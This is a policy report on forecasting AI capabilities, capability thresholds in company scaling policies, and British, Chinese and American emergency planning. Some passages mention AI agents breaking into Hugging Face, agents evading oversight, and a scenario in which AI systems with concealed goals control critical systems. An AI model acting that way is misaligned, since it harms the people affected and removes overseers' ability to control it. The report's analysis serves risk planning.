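Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the apparent jumps in ability came from the scoring methods. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the apparent jumps involved one of two all-or-nothing measures. When the researchers gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, its improvement with size looked smooth. They did not claim that abilities can never emerge abruptly.

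Their argument is much the same as the 20-step calculation, with digits in place of steps. It is less reassuring for governments than it sounds, because many real tasks, such as breaking into a network, either succeed or fail outright. But it suggests that partial progress is a better indicator. The AI Security Institute measures this by counting the steps a model completes in The Last Ones, a simulated attack, and Opus 4.6 got halfway through before any model had finished it. Measuring partial progress doesn't help with skills that nobody has thought to test.

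### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and 89 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). They answered 172 questions over four stages (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*) and could revise their answers as they debated. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for explanations that persuaded others.

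By September 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Four of them asked how well AI would perform on particular tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
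| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. The difference between their forecasts could have changed a decision like the earlier example of a $2 billion precaution, where the threshold for acting was a 4% probability. If each group had thought a danger as likely as the Olympiad result, a government would have acted on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'.

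One mistake about language models could have caused all four results, so they are weaker evidence than four independent results would be. Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The experts' advantage on these questions may also have come from optimism about their own field. On climate technology, the experts were again more optimistic than the superforecasters, but less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median prediction had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

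Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than two simple formulas, one based on no change and the other on the current trend continuing. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend formula. The owner of a watch-list entry should therefore start from the trend and ask forecasters to justify any departure from it.

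The tournament could not show whether experts or superforecasters had the better-founded view of long-term risk. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, from any cause, at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk.

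The sample and the wording of the question also matter here. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about such risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, people who gave the risk of extinction as odds produced estimates about a million times lower than those who gave percentages. If an official puts such an estimate into the rule p > C/(rL), the result may reflect the survey's design rather than the risk.

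### Errors of timing, adoption and politics

In 2025 the Institute began monthly surveys of AI scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters. In the first results, published in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a $1 million prize. Sarma and colleagues note that the panel disagreed widely, with a quarter of the experts putting the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less.

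A 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years comes to 4% a year. A proof produced with AI settled one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. A single early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast. Most of the panel correctly thought AI could do it, though they probably got the date wrong.

The same thing has happened with shorter-term forecasts. In a survey that closed on 11 May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) notes that METR had already measured 3.1 hours three days before the survey closed. In an earlier study of biological risk, most experts did not expect AI to reach a particular level of skill until 2030, but it had reached that level in early 2025. This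 error is easy to fix in a watch list, because that only requires better measurement of what AI can already do.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: an AI gains some capability, people use it widely, and society measurably changes. When American factories switched to electricity, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

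So far, people who reasoned directly from AI's capabilities to its social effects have tended to expect too much. Company executives predicted far larger job losses than appear in the data, and American unemployment fell while AI's score on real freelance projects rose tenfold. The tournament's climate forecasts fit this pattern too, since cheap hydrogen and carbon capture depend on building things. A government needs to correct forecasts of capabilities and forecasts of social effects separately. If it moved every date earlier by the same amount, too small a shift would leave it unprepared for a dangerous capability, and too large a shift would make it spend money on displaced workers too early.

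Political reactions have been the hardest to forecast. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Two days after the survey closed, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its directive. The Institute ruled that the directive did not count because Anthropic had released the models three days earlier.

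That ruling follows the wording of the question, but a foreign hospital that had just lost access would face the same problem however the question was resolved. The request to OpenAI two weeks later came before a launch and limited who could use GPT-5.6, but it was not an order. Forecasters need a precise question to settle who was right, but a government's entry should cover several versions of the event, because officials need to know whether anything of the kind is about to happen.

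Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to European legal powers due to take effect in August 2026. Others expected a late one because they thought voluntary restraint by companies would make government action unnecessary. The United States acted first, using a 2018 export law against a company that had been restraining itself. Reviewing existing emergency powers might have been more useful than estimating a date.

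### What a list from 2020 caught

Forecasts only answer questions that somebody has asked. In June 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, published a list of 47 developments that might change the world before advanced AI arrived. He collected them by brainstorming, asking others and reading lists of emerging technologies, and he deliberately included doubtful ones. Six entries can be compared with events up to December 2026:

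| Entry in 2020 | What happened | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing consolidation, which could let one country restrict AI research through chips | The United States has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022 | Close, including the use of chips as a lever |
| Prediction tools | AI systems forecast about as well as professionals on short-term questions | Close |
| Change in investment | Companies invested in AI on an unprecedented scale | Right in general, though his example was national megaprojects |
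| A warning shot, meaning a convincing real-world failure of alignment | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 | Close |
| Automation of human labour | Hiring of young people fell in exposed jobs, without mass unemployment | Partial so far |
| Shift in the importance of governments and corporations | The US government began to control access to new models | Fits, but almost any change would have |

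This is a good result for what Kokotajlo called a "fun speculative brainstorm", but the selection is flattering because these entries are easy to match with known events. The list also includes artificial intelligence made from brain tissue and the formation of a world government.

Some of the list's success comes from including opposite outcomes. One entry is a dramatic improvement in computing hardware, and the next is stagnation. Another pair covers spies gaining the advantage over counterspies and the reverse. The investment entry covers a rush either towards advanced AI or away from it. Such a list will seldom miss an event, but it doesn't show which outcome to prepare for.

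The list also has no entry for a mathematical break in cryptography, and large-scale hacking appears mainly as a consequence of better espionage. It does include a major leak of a company's secret AI research, but DeepSeek had much the same effect by giving its model away. An entry defined by its effect, such as "foreign developers suddenly obtain a near-frontier model", would have covered a leak, a theft and a free release.

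None of the 47 entries had a date, a threshold or an owner. Kokotajlo added a button that generated random futures from probabilities the reader chose, but he warned that it ignored connections between entries. The same warning applies to a government's list, because a system failure like the Hugging Face break-in makes new restrictions more likely. Treating the two as unrelated would understate the chance of both happening.

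An open-ended list is therefore an easy way to find missing categories. An official could have gone through this one in 2021 and asked which ministry would deal with each entry, but could not have learned from it when to expect them.

### AI forecasters

The entry on prediction tools is directly relevant to how governments could maintain such a list. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI systems, or bots, and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. It compares the combined forecasts of the ten best bots with the combined forecasts of the professionals. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

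In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed the professional forecasters by 20.03 points per question. By spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead (Metaculus, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the summer gap at 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

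Results from other contests are similar. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with one of the companies that build the agents. By then, several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuous test. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* notes that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable with time.

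Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its paper *Not So Fast* argues that an AI that draws on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, while the company's own forecasters kept theirs steady through a recent scare about interest rates and were right. The company has an obvious commercial interest, and its statement that professionals lead on Metaculus "by a large margin" no longer fits the 2026 results. Its point about herding is still a good one, because if ten AI systems all read the same prices and news, their agreement adds little evidence.

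The main attraction of AI forecasters is their low cost. A team of superforecasters charges thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). An AI can answer hundreds of questions and update every answer the next day. The Forecasting Research Institute already runs a public dashboard on which four leading models forecast catastrophes, epidemics, cyber incidents and other harms (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026).

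A government could use similar forecasts to keep a watch list up to date. Each week, several AI systems could forecast every indicator, such as next quarter's gap between open and closed models. Their forecasts would be combined, and the entry's owner would get an alert if the combined forecast moved by more than a set amount. With 40 indicators, this would produce 2,080 combined forecasts a year. If noise pushed 1% of them past the alert level, owners would get about 21 false alerts a year, which is tolerable if the first response is only a check.

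The team of bots should be small. In the spring, Metaculus got similar results from teams of two to ten bots and worse ones from larger teams, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind the professionals. Publishing the reasoning behind the forecasts would also help. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does this for political events and shows forecasts by experts, Metaculus users and AI side by side. Officials could then concentrate on the questions where the three disagree.

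On 10 September the dashboard gave a 6% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Individual models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), and the human experts' median was 2%. If a government set 4% as its threshold for acting, whether it acted would depend on which model it used. Nobody can check which estimate is right, because accuracy on ordinary questions shows little about accuracy on unlikely events. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 1% chance, about one should happen. If two or three happen, the cause may be chance or a serious bias.

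Large samples of ordinary forecasts don't remove this doubt. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million human forecasts and market contracts. Their probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the areas with the most serious consequences.

### Questions that forecasts can answer

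Sarma and colleagues find that some inputs to forecasts have predictive value. Spending on data centres and the supply of computing power are driven by economics and take years to change direction. The relation between computing power and a model's average error has also been regular. Forecasts of these quantities can inform decisions about testing capacity or electricity supply over the next year or two.

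Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive are a much worse guide. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 2060, and a year later it was 2047. When researchers in the later survey were asked about the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. The Metaculus community forecast, which uses an easier definition of AGI, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The Institute's panel, using a demanding definition, gave a median of 2050 this spring, assuming AGI arrives this century.

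These repeated revisions towards earlier dates suggest that forecasters have been slow to learn from the evidence. A forecast that makes full use of the evidence should be about as likely to move later as earlier, because forecasters who expect to revise their date in one direction should do so at once. Officials can't conclude that the next revision will also be earlier, but they have good reason to plan for dates well before the median.

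Policymakers get more from conditional forecasts, which estimate how an outcome would differ if something else changed. Sarma and colleagues recommend them, and the Institute's panel has begun to supply some. The median expert expects the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion, or 52% more, if it progresses rapidly. A finance ministry could use the difference to judge how much extra security is worth buying. Alexander cautions that researchers have yet to establish how well AI systems handle conditional questions, so for now these forecasts need human experts.

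Conditional forecasts can also show which signposts will distinguish slow AI progress from rapid progress. For 2026 the experts expected losses of $25 billion with slow progress and $31 billion with rapid progress. The Binance theft alone came to $6.3 billion, more than the difference between the two forecasts. If the FBI's total includes that theft, one crime could make a slow year look like a rapid one, so a government would learn more from counting successful attacks than from adding up the losses.

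## Capability thresholds as a list of triggers

Nobody can reliably forecast when AI will gain a dangerous ability, but a company or a government can decide in advance what it will do when that happens. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives the most explicit early list of such abilities. Karnofsky designed each entry for an if-then commitment, in which a developer promises that if a model has capability X, it will delay the model unless safeguards Y are in place. Capability X, which he calls a tripwire, would be a threshold on a watch list, and it becomes a trigger when the commitment ties it to a response.

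By December 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of this kind but had explained little about how they chose their thresholds. Karnofsky tried to supply the reasoning. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

### What belongs on the list

Karnofsky has five criteria for a tripwire:

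- There is a plausible account of how the capability would lead to harm.
- The safeguards may be hard to put in place. Developers can adopt cheap and quick ones straight away, without waiting for a trigger.
- Without safeguards, there is a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a decisive test.
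- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

The damage criterion takes into account society's ability to adapt. For example, AI that helps with fraud might not meet it, because banks would probably improve their defences after the first incidents. In principle, Karnofsky wants the safeguards to prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful products. This condition is equivalent to the rule p > C/(rL).

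He calls the decisive test a "limit eval", which is the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run. Developers can use cheaper tests first, as long as any model that could pass the limit eval would also pass them. A model that fails one of these is probably far from the threshold. If a model passes the limit eval, no practical test could still show that it is safe, so its developer should assume it may have crossed the threshold.

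The list has six entries: two on chemical and biological weapons, two on hacking, one on persuasion and one on automated AI research. The first is AI that can guide a non-expert in making a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have the necessary expertise, and very few of those would want to use it this way. A model that advised as well as an expert would greatly increase the number of people who could make such a weapon. Researchers could test for this by giving non-experts safe tasks of similar difficulty and comparing those who had the model's help with those who had only ordinary sources.

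Another entry is AI that dramatically speeds up the discovery of valuable software flaws, so that attackers could find them faster than defenders could patch them. Karnofsky cites estimates that the 2017 NotPetya attack caused $10 billion in damage, but he considers the case for the hacking entries weaker than for some others, partly because defenders can use the same AI. He proposes giving the model to experienced vulnerability researchers to test whether it helps them find and exploit flaws much faster.

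Project Glasswing came close to being such a test, but its results could not separate Mythos Preview's skill from the effect of giving participants free usage. A proper test would give a comparison group the same usage budget with an older model.

### Different lines for the same danger

In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the frameworks of the three leading companies.

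| Company and version | Hacking | Chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | No threshold | Two levels, for known and novel weapons |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 (September 2025) | One level, defined by the extra harm a model would cause | One level |
| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | Two levels, defined by what a model can do | Two levels |

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current on 2 December. Its earlier policy had named hacking as a danger but put off setting a threshold for it. The company dropped the category on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview.

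OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, met the lower of OpenAI's two hacking thresholds, and the company responded with extra safeguards and a trusted-access programme. GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in one evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one, yet it met none of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy. Anterola and colleagues use this contrast to argue for a common minimum. But Anthropic was the more cautious company, since it kept its model from the public without any trigger. The weakness of this approach is that Anthropic could just as easily have chosen to release the model.

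The proposed minimum is one full completion of The Last Ones with a fixed computing budget. The proposal applies this threshold to the lower end of a confidence interval so that a single lucky run would not trigger the rule. But with the statistical method it names, one success in ten attempts already puts the lower end above zero, at about 0.25%, so the first success would trigger the rule anyway. That is acceptable if the first response is inexpensive, and it avoids an argument over whether the right threshold is 30% or 60%.

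They also estimate how much harm a model would add, by multiplying the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracting the harm that would occur without AI. They adjust the result for how widely the model is available. On their assumptions, public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cybercrime. To bring this below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. These figures are illustrative and leave out defensive uses of AI, although nearly three-quarters of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defenders' AI is most mature. But the method shows why a threshold should take account of the type of release, since a model that is acceptable inside a company could be unacceptable as an open-weight download.

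### Tests that miss an ability or come too late

If a model completes a simulated attack 10% of the time, a test of ten attempts has a 35% chance of missing that ability (0.9¹⁰). With 30 attempts, the chance falls to 4%. More attempts do not help if the computing budget is too small, as it may have been for The Last Ones.

Good tests can also take too long. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The results did not show that the risk was high either, and the company called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a laboratory trial, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

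One answer is to treat a threshold as crossed unless the developer can show otherwise. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI later did the same with GPT-5, each without conclusive evidence that its model had crossed one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers announced early-warning alerts in 2025 or could not rule out that their models had crossed a threshold. This approach reduces the danger from late tests but produces more false alarms. Companies can tolerate false alarms when the safeguard is a filter on harmful requests, but they would find it much harder to halt development on the same evidence.

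Safeguards also need testing after a trigger has put them in place. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Nobody at the company had noticed the gap earlier.

### Lines that move

In April 2026, Anthropic said that "many models already" met its threshold for novel weapons if the threshold was read literally. The company thought this reading missed the risk it cared about, and rewrote the threshold in May. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to do the same when a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless. He would like companies to honour a threshold even when they think a case should not count, because otherwise the commitment means little.

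Some rewording is reasonable, since people will soon stop taking a threshold seriously if it catches harmless models. Karnofsky expected developers to revise their first attempts. But the company whose model is close to a threshold also decides whether to change it. Anthropic's board has to approve changes, and the company publishes them, but no outsider can block one. A simple safeguard would be to apply a looser threshold only to models whose training began after the change.

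A threshold can also come to allow more risk without any change in its wording. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises frameworks that compare each new model with existing AI, because risk can then grow through steps that each seem small. If ten successive models each raise the risk by 10%, the total is about 2.6 times the original. A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices make weapons, for example, compares models with the tools available in 2021.

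The threshold for automated AI research shows how long a dispute can last. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold. Four days later, the company said in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, observes that waiting for benchmark results would have meant deciding after the research had taken place. But the public cannot check the decision, because Anthropic has withheld some of the forecasts. The decision also had no immediate consequence that outsiders could see, and the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

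### The cost of stopping alone

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a much clearer consequence. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed itself to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In February 2026 it replaced this with a conditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits it to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research:

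- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

The policy requires no delay if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, or cannot prove that its safeguards are strong. In a close race, this is the most likely situation and the one in which a company would lose the most by pausing.

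Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also thought that governments had been slow to act and that no company could achieve the strongest security without state help. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been free to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. Outsiders had therefore been relying on a weaker promise than many of them thought.

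In the earlier example of a $2 billion action, the bar for acting was a probability of 4%. Suppose the action is a pause by a company that would bear only a tenth of the loss. The company's own bar is then 40%. If its rivals carry on, so that the pause avoids 5% of the loss instead of 50%, the bar rises to 400%, which no probability can reach.

Companies do sometimes accept such costs. Anthropic's policy allows it to pause in other situations, and in November it postponed training its next model. It also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). These steps are evidence that a company may act alone. But Anthropic chose their timing and length itself, and Amodei set out principles for legislation in the same essay.

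### Harms that nobody listed

None of Karnofsky's six entries clearly covers an AI that finds new mathematical attacks on encryption. Mass job loss is also missing, and AI agents that evade oversight appear only among his suggestions for further work. He acknowledged that the list was incomplete and proposed a formal exercise to map all plausible threats.

His partial answer is to use one capability on the list as a proxy for several. An AI that can do AI research can probably do other kinds of research too, so an AI that reached this threshold would justify a search for dangers that nobody had listed. This might have helped with encryption, where the code-breaking skill came from general mathematical ability. It would not have helped with harms that depend on how people use AI, such as job loss, because testing the model alone cannot measure them.

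### When a government holds the trigger

A government can set a trigger for any model, while a company's trigger covers only its own. The government can even set one for a foreign open-weight model it cannot stop, because it can respond in ways other than restriction, such as ordering hospitals to patch their software or buying vaccines. It also has reason to count the whole loss to the public, and it can bind every developer in the country at once. In the example above, these two differences would lower the bar back towards 4%. Foreign rivals would still keep it higher, and Barnett argues that lasting restraint therefore needs international verification.

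Anterola and colleagues note that California's SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for falling short of a minimum standard shared by all developers. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vague thresholds or none at all.

Governments have so far preferred to measure the computing power used in training, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes as a proxy for capability. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports above 10²⁶. Such a number is hard to dispute, and a developer knows it before training starts, whereas a capability test needs a model that already exists. But a fixed threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Even at the lowest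 rate of improvement Barnett cites, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations this year will need only a third as many next year. A government could use computing power to decide which models to test early, and the test results to decide what to do about them.

Political control also has drawbacks. A government worried about losing a race with China may ignore a trigger, and a government under pressure may act without any threshold, as the Commerce Department did in June. Legislation is also slow to change, while Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A legislature could define the harm to prevent and the powers available, and let a technical agency update the tests.

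For hacking, the agency could keep the halfway mark in The Last Ones as its threshold for readiness work and add a second threshold at the first full completion by any model, American or foreign. Crossing the second threshold would require the agency to run its own tests within two weeks and warn the operators of critical systems. The agency could restrict a release only if those tests confirmed the danger and showed that the developer's safeguards had failed.

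## How Britain, China and the United States plan for AI shocks

A government that wants to set its own triggers needs people to watch the indicators, someone to decide what they mean, and legal powers established before an emergency. Britain, China and the United States each have some of these. By early December 2026, none of them had published a list that tied AI thresholds to specific government actions.

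### Britain's five futures for 2030

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, published its second set of scenarios for AI in 2030. It had prepared the first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertainties that seemed important and hard to predict, and gave each one two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. They discarded those that made no sense, which left 13, and voted for the five they thought most varied and informative.

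For the new set, the office kept the method and most of the uncertainties but rewrote the evidence and the stories. It also made job losses a separate uncertainty from adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. The six uncertainties are now capability, distribution (how many companies and countries have frontier models, and who can use them), security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation.

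Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. The scale covers only outcomes the office considers plausible by 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than today's, and a security score of 5 still allows for some malicious use. Slow Burn, the calmest scenario, scores 1 for capability, adoption and displacement, 3 for distribution and cooperation, and 4 for security.

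| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | Jobs | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses limited to certain roles and sectors | Defenders mostly keep up |
| Open Frontier | The same, but open-weight models are nearly as good as closed ones | Considerable losses | Attackers mostly outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Some losses and many new jobs | Mostly secure, with shared standards among allies |
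| Transformation Economy | The same | Large losses in office work | Generally safe |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Widespread losses | AI systems with concealed goals control critical systems |

Augmented Growth is new. The office added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

The scenarios include no new British government policies, so officials can add one and see what difference it makes. Suppose the Treasury plans to pay for retraining with a tax on AI companies' profits in Britain. In the Transformation Economy scenario, most of the profits go abroad, so the tax would raise little money just when many office workers needed help.

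The office left probabilities out of the project. It argues that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved with more data or calculation. The scenarios also overlap, and the world could move from one to another, so a 20% chance of Slow Burn would be hard to interpret.

Officials still have to decide how much to spend, and they can do so by calculating how likely a scenario must be to justify a measure's cost. Suppose a measure costs £200 million and would avoid £4 billion of losses in Open Frontier but nothing in the other scenarios. It is worth funding if a future like Open Frontier is more than 5% likely. Ministers may find it easier to agree on whether the chance is above 5% than on an exact figure. If the measure would also avoid £4 billion of losses in Take-Off, it is worth funding if the combined chance of the two scenarios is more than 5%.

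The office hopes the scenarios will help to provide early warnings, and departments could use events from the stories as signposts. Events that occur in more than one scenario would be poor signposts. For example, in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, a stock market correction hits AI companies in 2028 and open-weight models gain on closed ones. Departments could better tell these two scenarios apart by tracking whether defenders repair software flaws faster than attackers exploit them, since the scenarios' security scores are 4 and 2.

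Signposts can also show that a scenario is out of date. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both have the lowest capability score, at which AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs by itself. Within five months of publication, an internal Anthropic model had found the core of a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so both scenarios already understate AI's ability in mathematics. They may still be right about work that is harder to check. In Slow Burn, junior workers suffer most, often because firms hire fewer of them, which is close to the pattern in the American payroll data.

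### The risk register and the wrong pandemic

Britain estimates probabilities in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case and estimate the chance that it will happen within two years for malicious acts, such as terrorism, or within five years for accidents and natural hazards. They place the risk in one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%.

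Risks in the lowest band can differ enough to justify different decisions. By the rule p > C/(rL), a £100 million precaution that would halve a £400 billion loss is worth buying if the chance of the loss exceeds 0.05%. A 0.1% chance would therefore justify it, but a 0.01% chance in the same band would not. The reasonable worst case also leaves out highly unlikely versions of an event, the ones that worry many AI researchers most. A horizon of two or five years gives departments little reason to begin a defence that takes ten years.

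The 2023 edition treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that gradually erodes the economy, society or national security. In 2025 the government moved chronic risks into a separate analysis. The label suits a slow decline in hiring better than the release of a dangerous model or a sudden break in encryption, where the decisive events may take days. The register lists cyber attacks on infrastructure as acute risks, and plans for those attacks would help whether or not the attackers used AI. But plans that start from an attack give nobody a reason to act on earlier signs, such as a new model's test results.

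Britain's preparations for a pandemic show that a government can foresee a general danger and still misjudge the form it will take. In its 2017 risk register, the government estimated that pandemic influenza could kill up to 750,000 people in Britain, but that a new infectious disease would probably kill no more than 100. COVID-19 later killed more than 200,000.

The first report of Britain's COVID-19 inquiry, in 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and concerned influenza. The strategy was designed to cope with the effects of a virus that would spread anyway, so officials had done too little to prepare for mass testing, contact tracing or lockdowns. Stockpiled antiviral drugs were useless against a coronavirus, although stockpiled protective equipment helped somewhat.

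The equivalent mistake for AI would be to plan only for another Mythos. A government could learn to manage the staged release of an American hacking model, then face a Chinese open-weight model that helps people make pathogens. The inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on a single reasonable worst case. The Government Office for Science's five futures could help if departments use them to identify preparations that would be useful in several of those futures.

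### China's emergency system

In February 2025, China's new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security as areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. One entry in a list may be limited evidence for that, but two months later President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

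China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of emergencies into four phases: preventing and preparing for them, watching for warning signs, rescuing people and limiting harm, and rebuilding. In September 2025 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, applied the same phases to generative AI in voluntary guidelines. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

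Other parts of China's system are compulsory. Since August 2023, companies have had to register generative AI capable of influencing opinion and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks to test for, including discrimination, breaches of individual rights and content the government forbids. Few of these tests would reveal whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

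Zhang and colleagues, who work at Chinese, British and American universities, propose using this registration system to prevent catastrophes. Their tool is the frontier safety policy, the kind of framework that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published. They suggest two additions to the process:

- Developers already submit documents about their training data and monitoring plans. They would also submit a safety policy that names several thresholds above the model's current ability, along with the safeguards for each.
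- Developers already test for the 31 risks. They would also test for catastrophic ones, perhaps with a set of tests from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

The main advantage is enforcement. No outsider can stop an American developer from loosening its own policy, whereas a Chinese regulator could refuse to register a Chinese developer's model. Chinese companies have also done little voluntarily. Three promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but none has. Five of the other 17 signatories have not done so either. In a survey of 13 Chinese developers, only three had published the results of risk tests.

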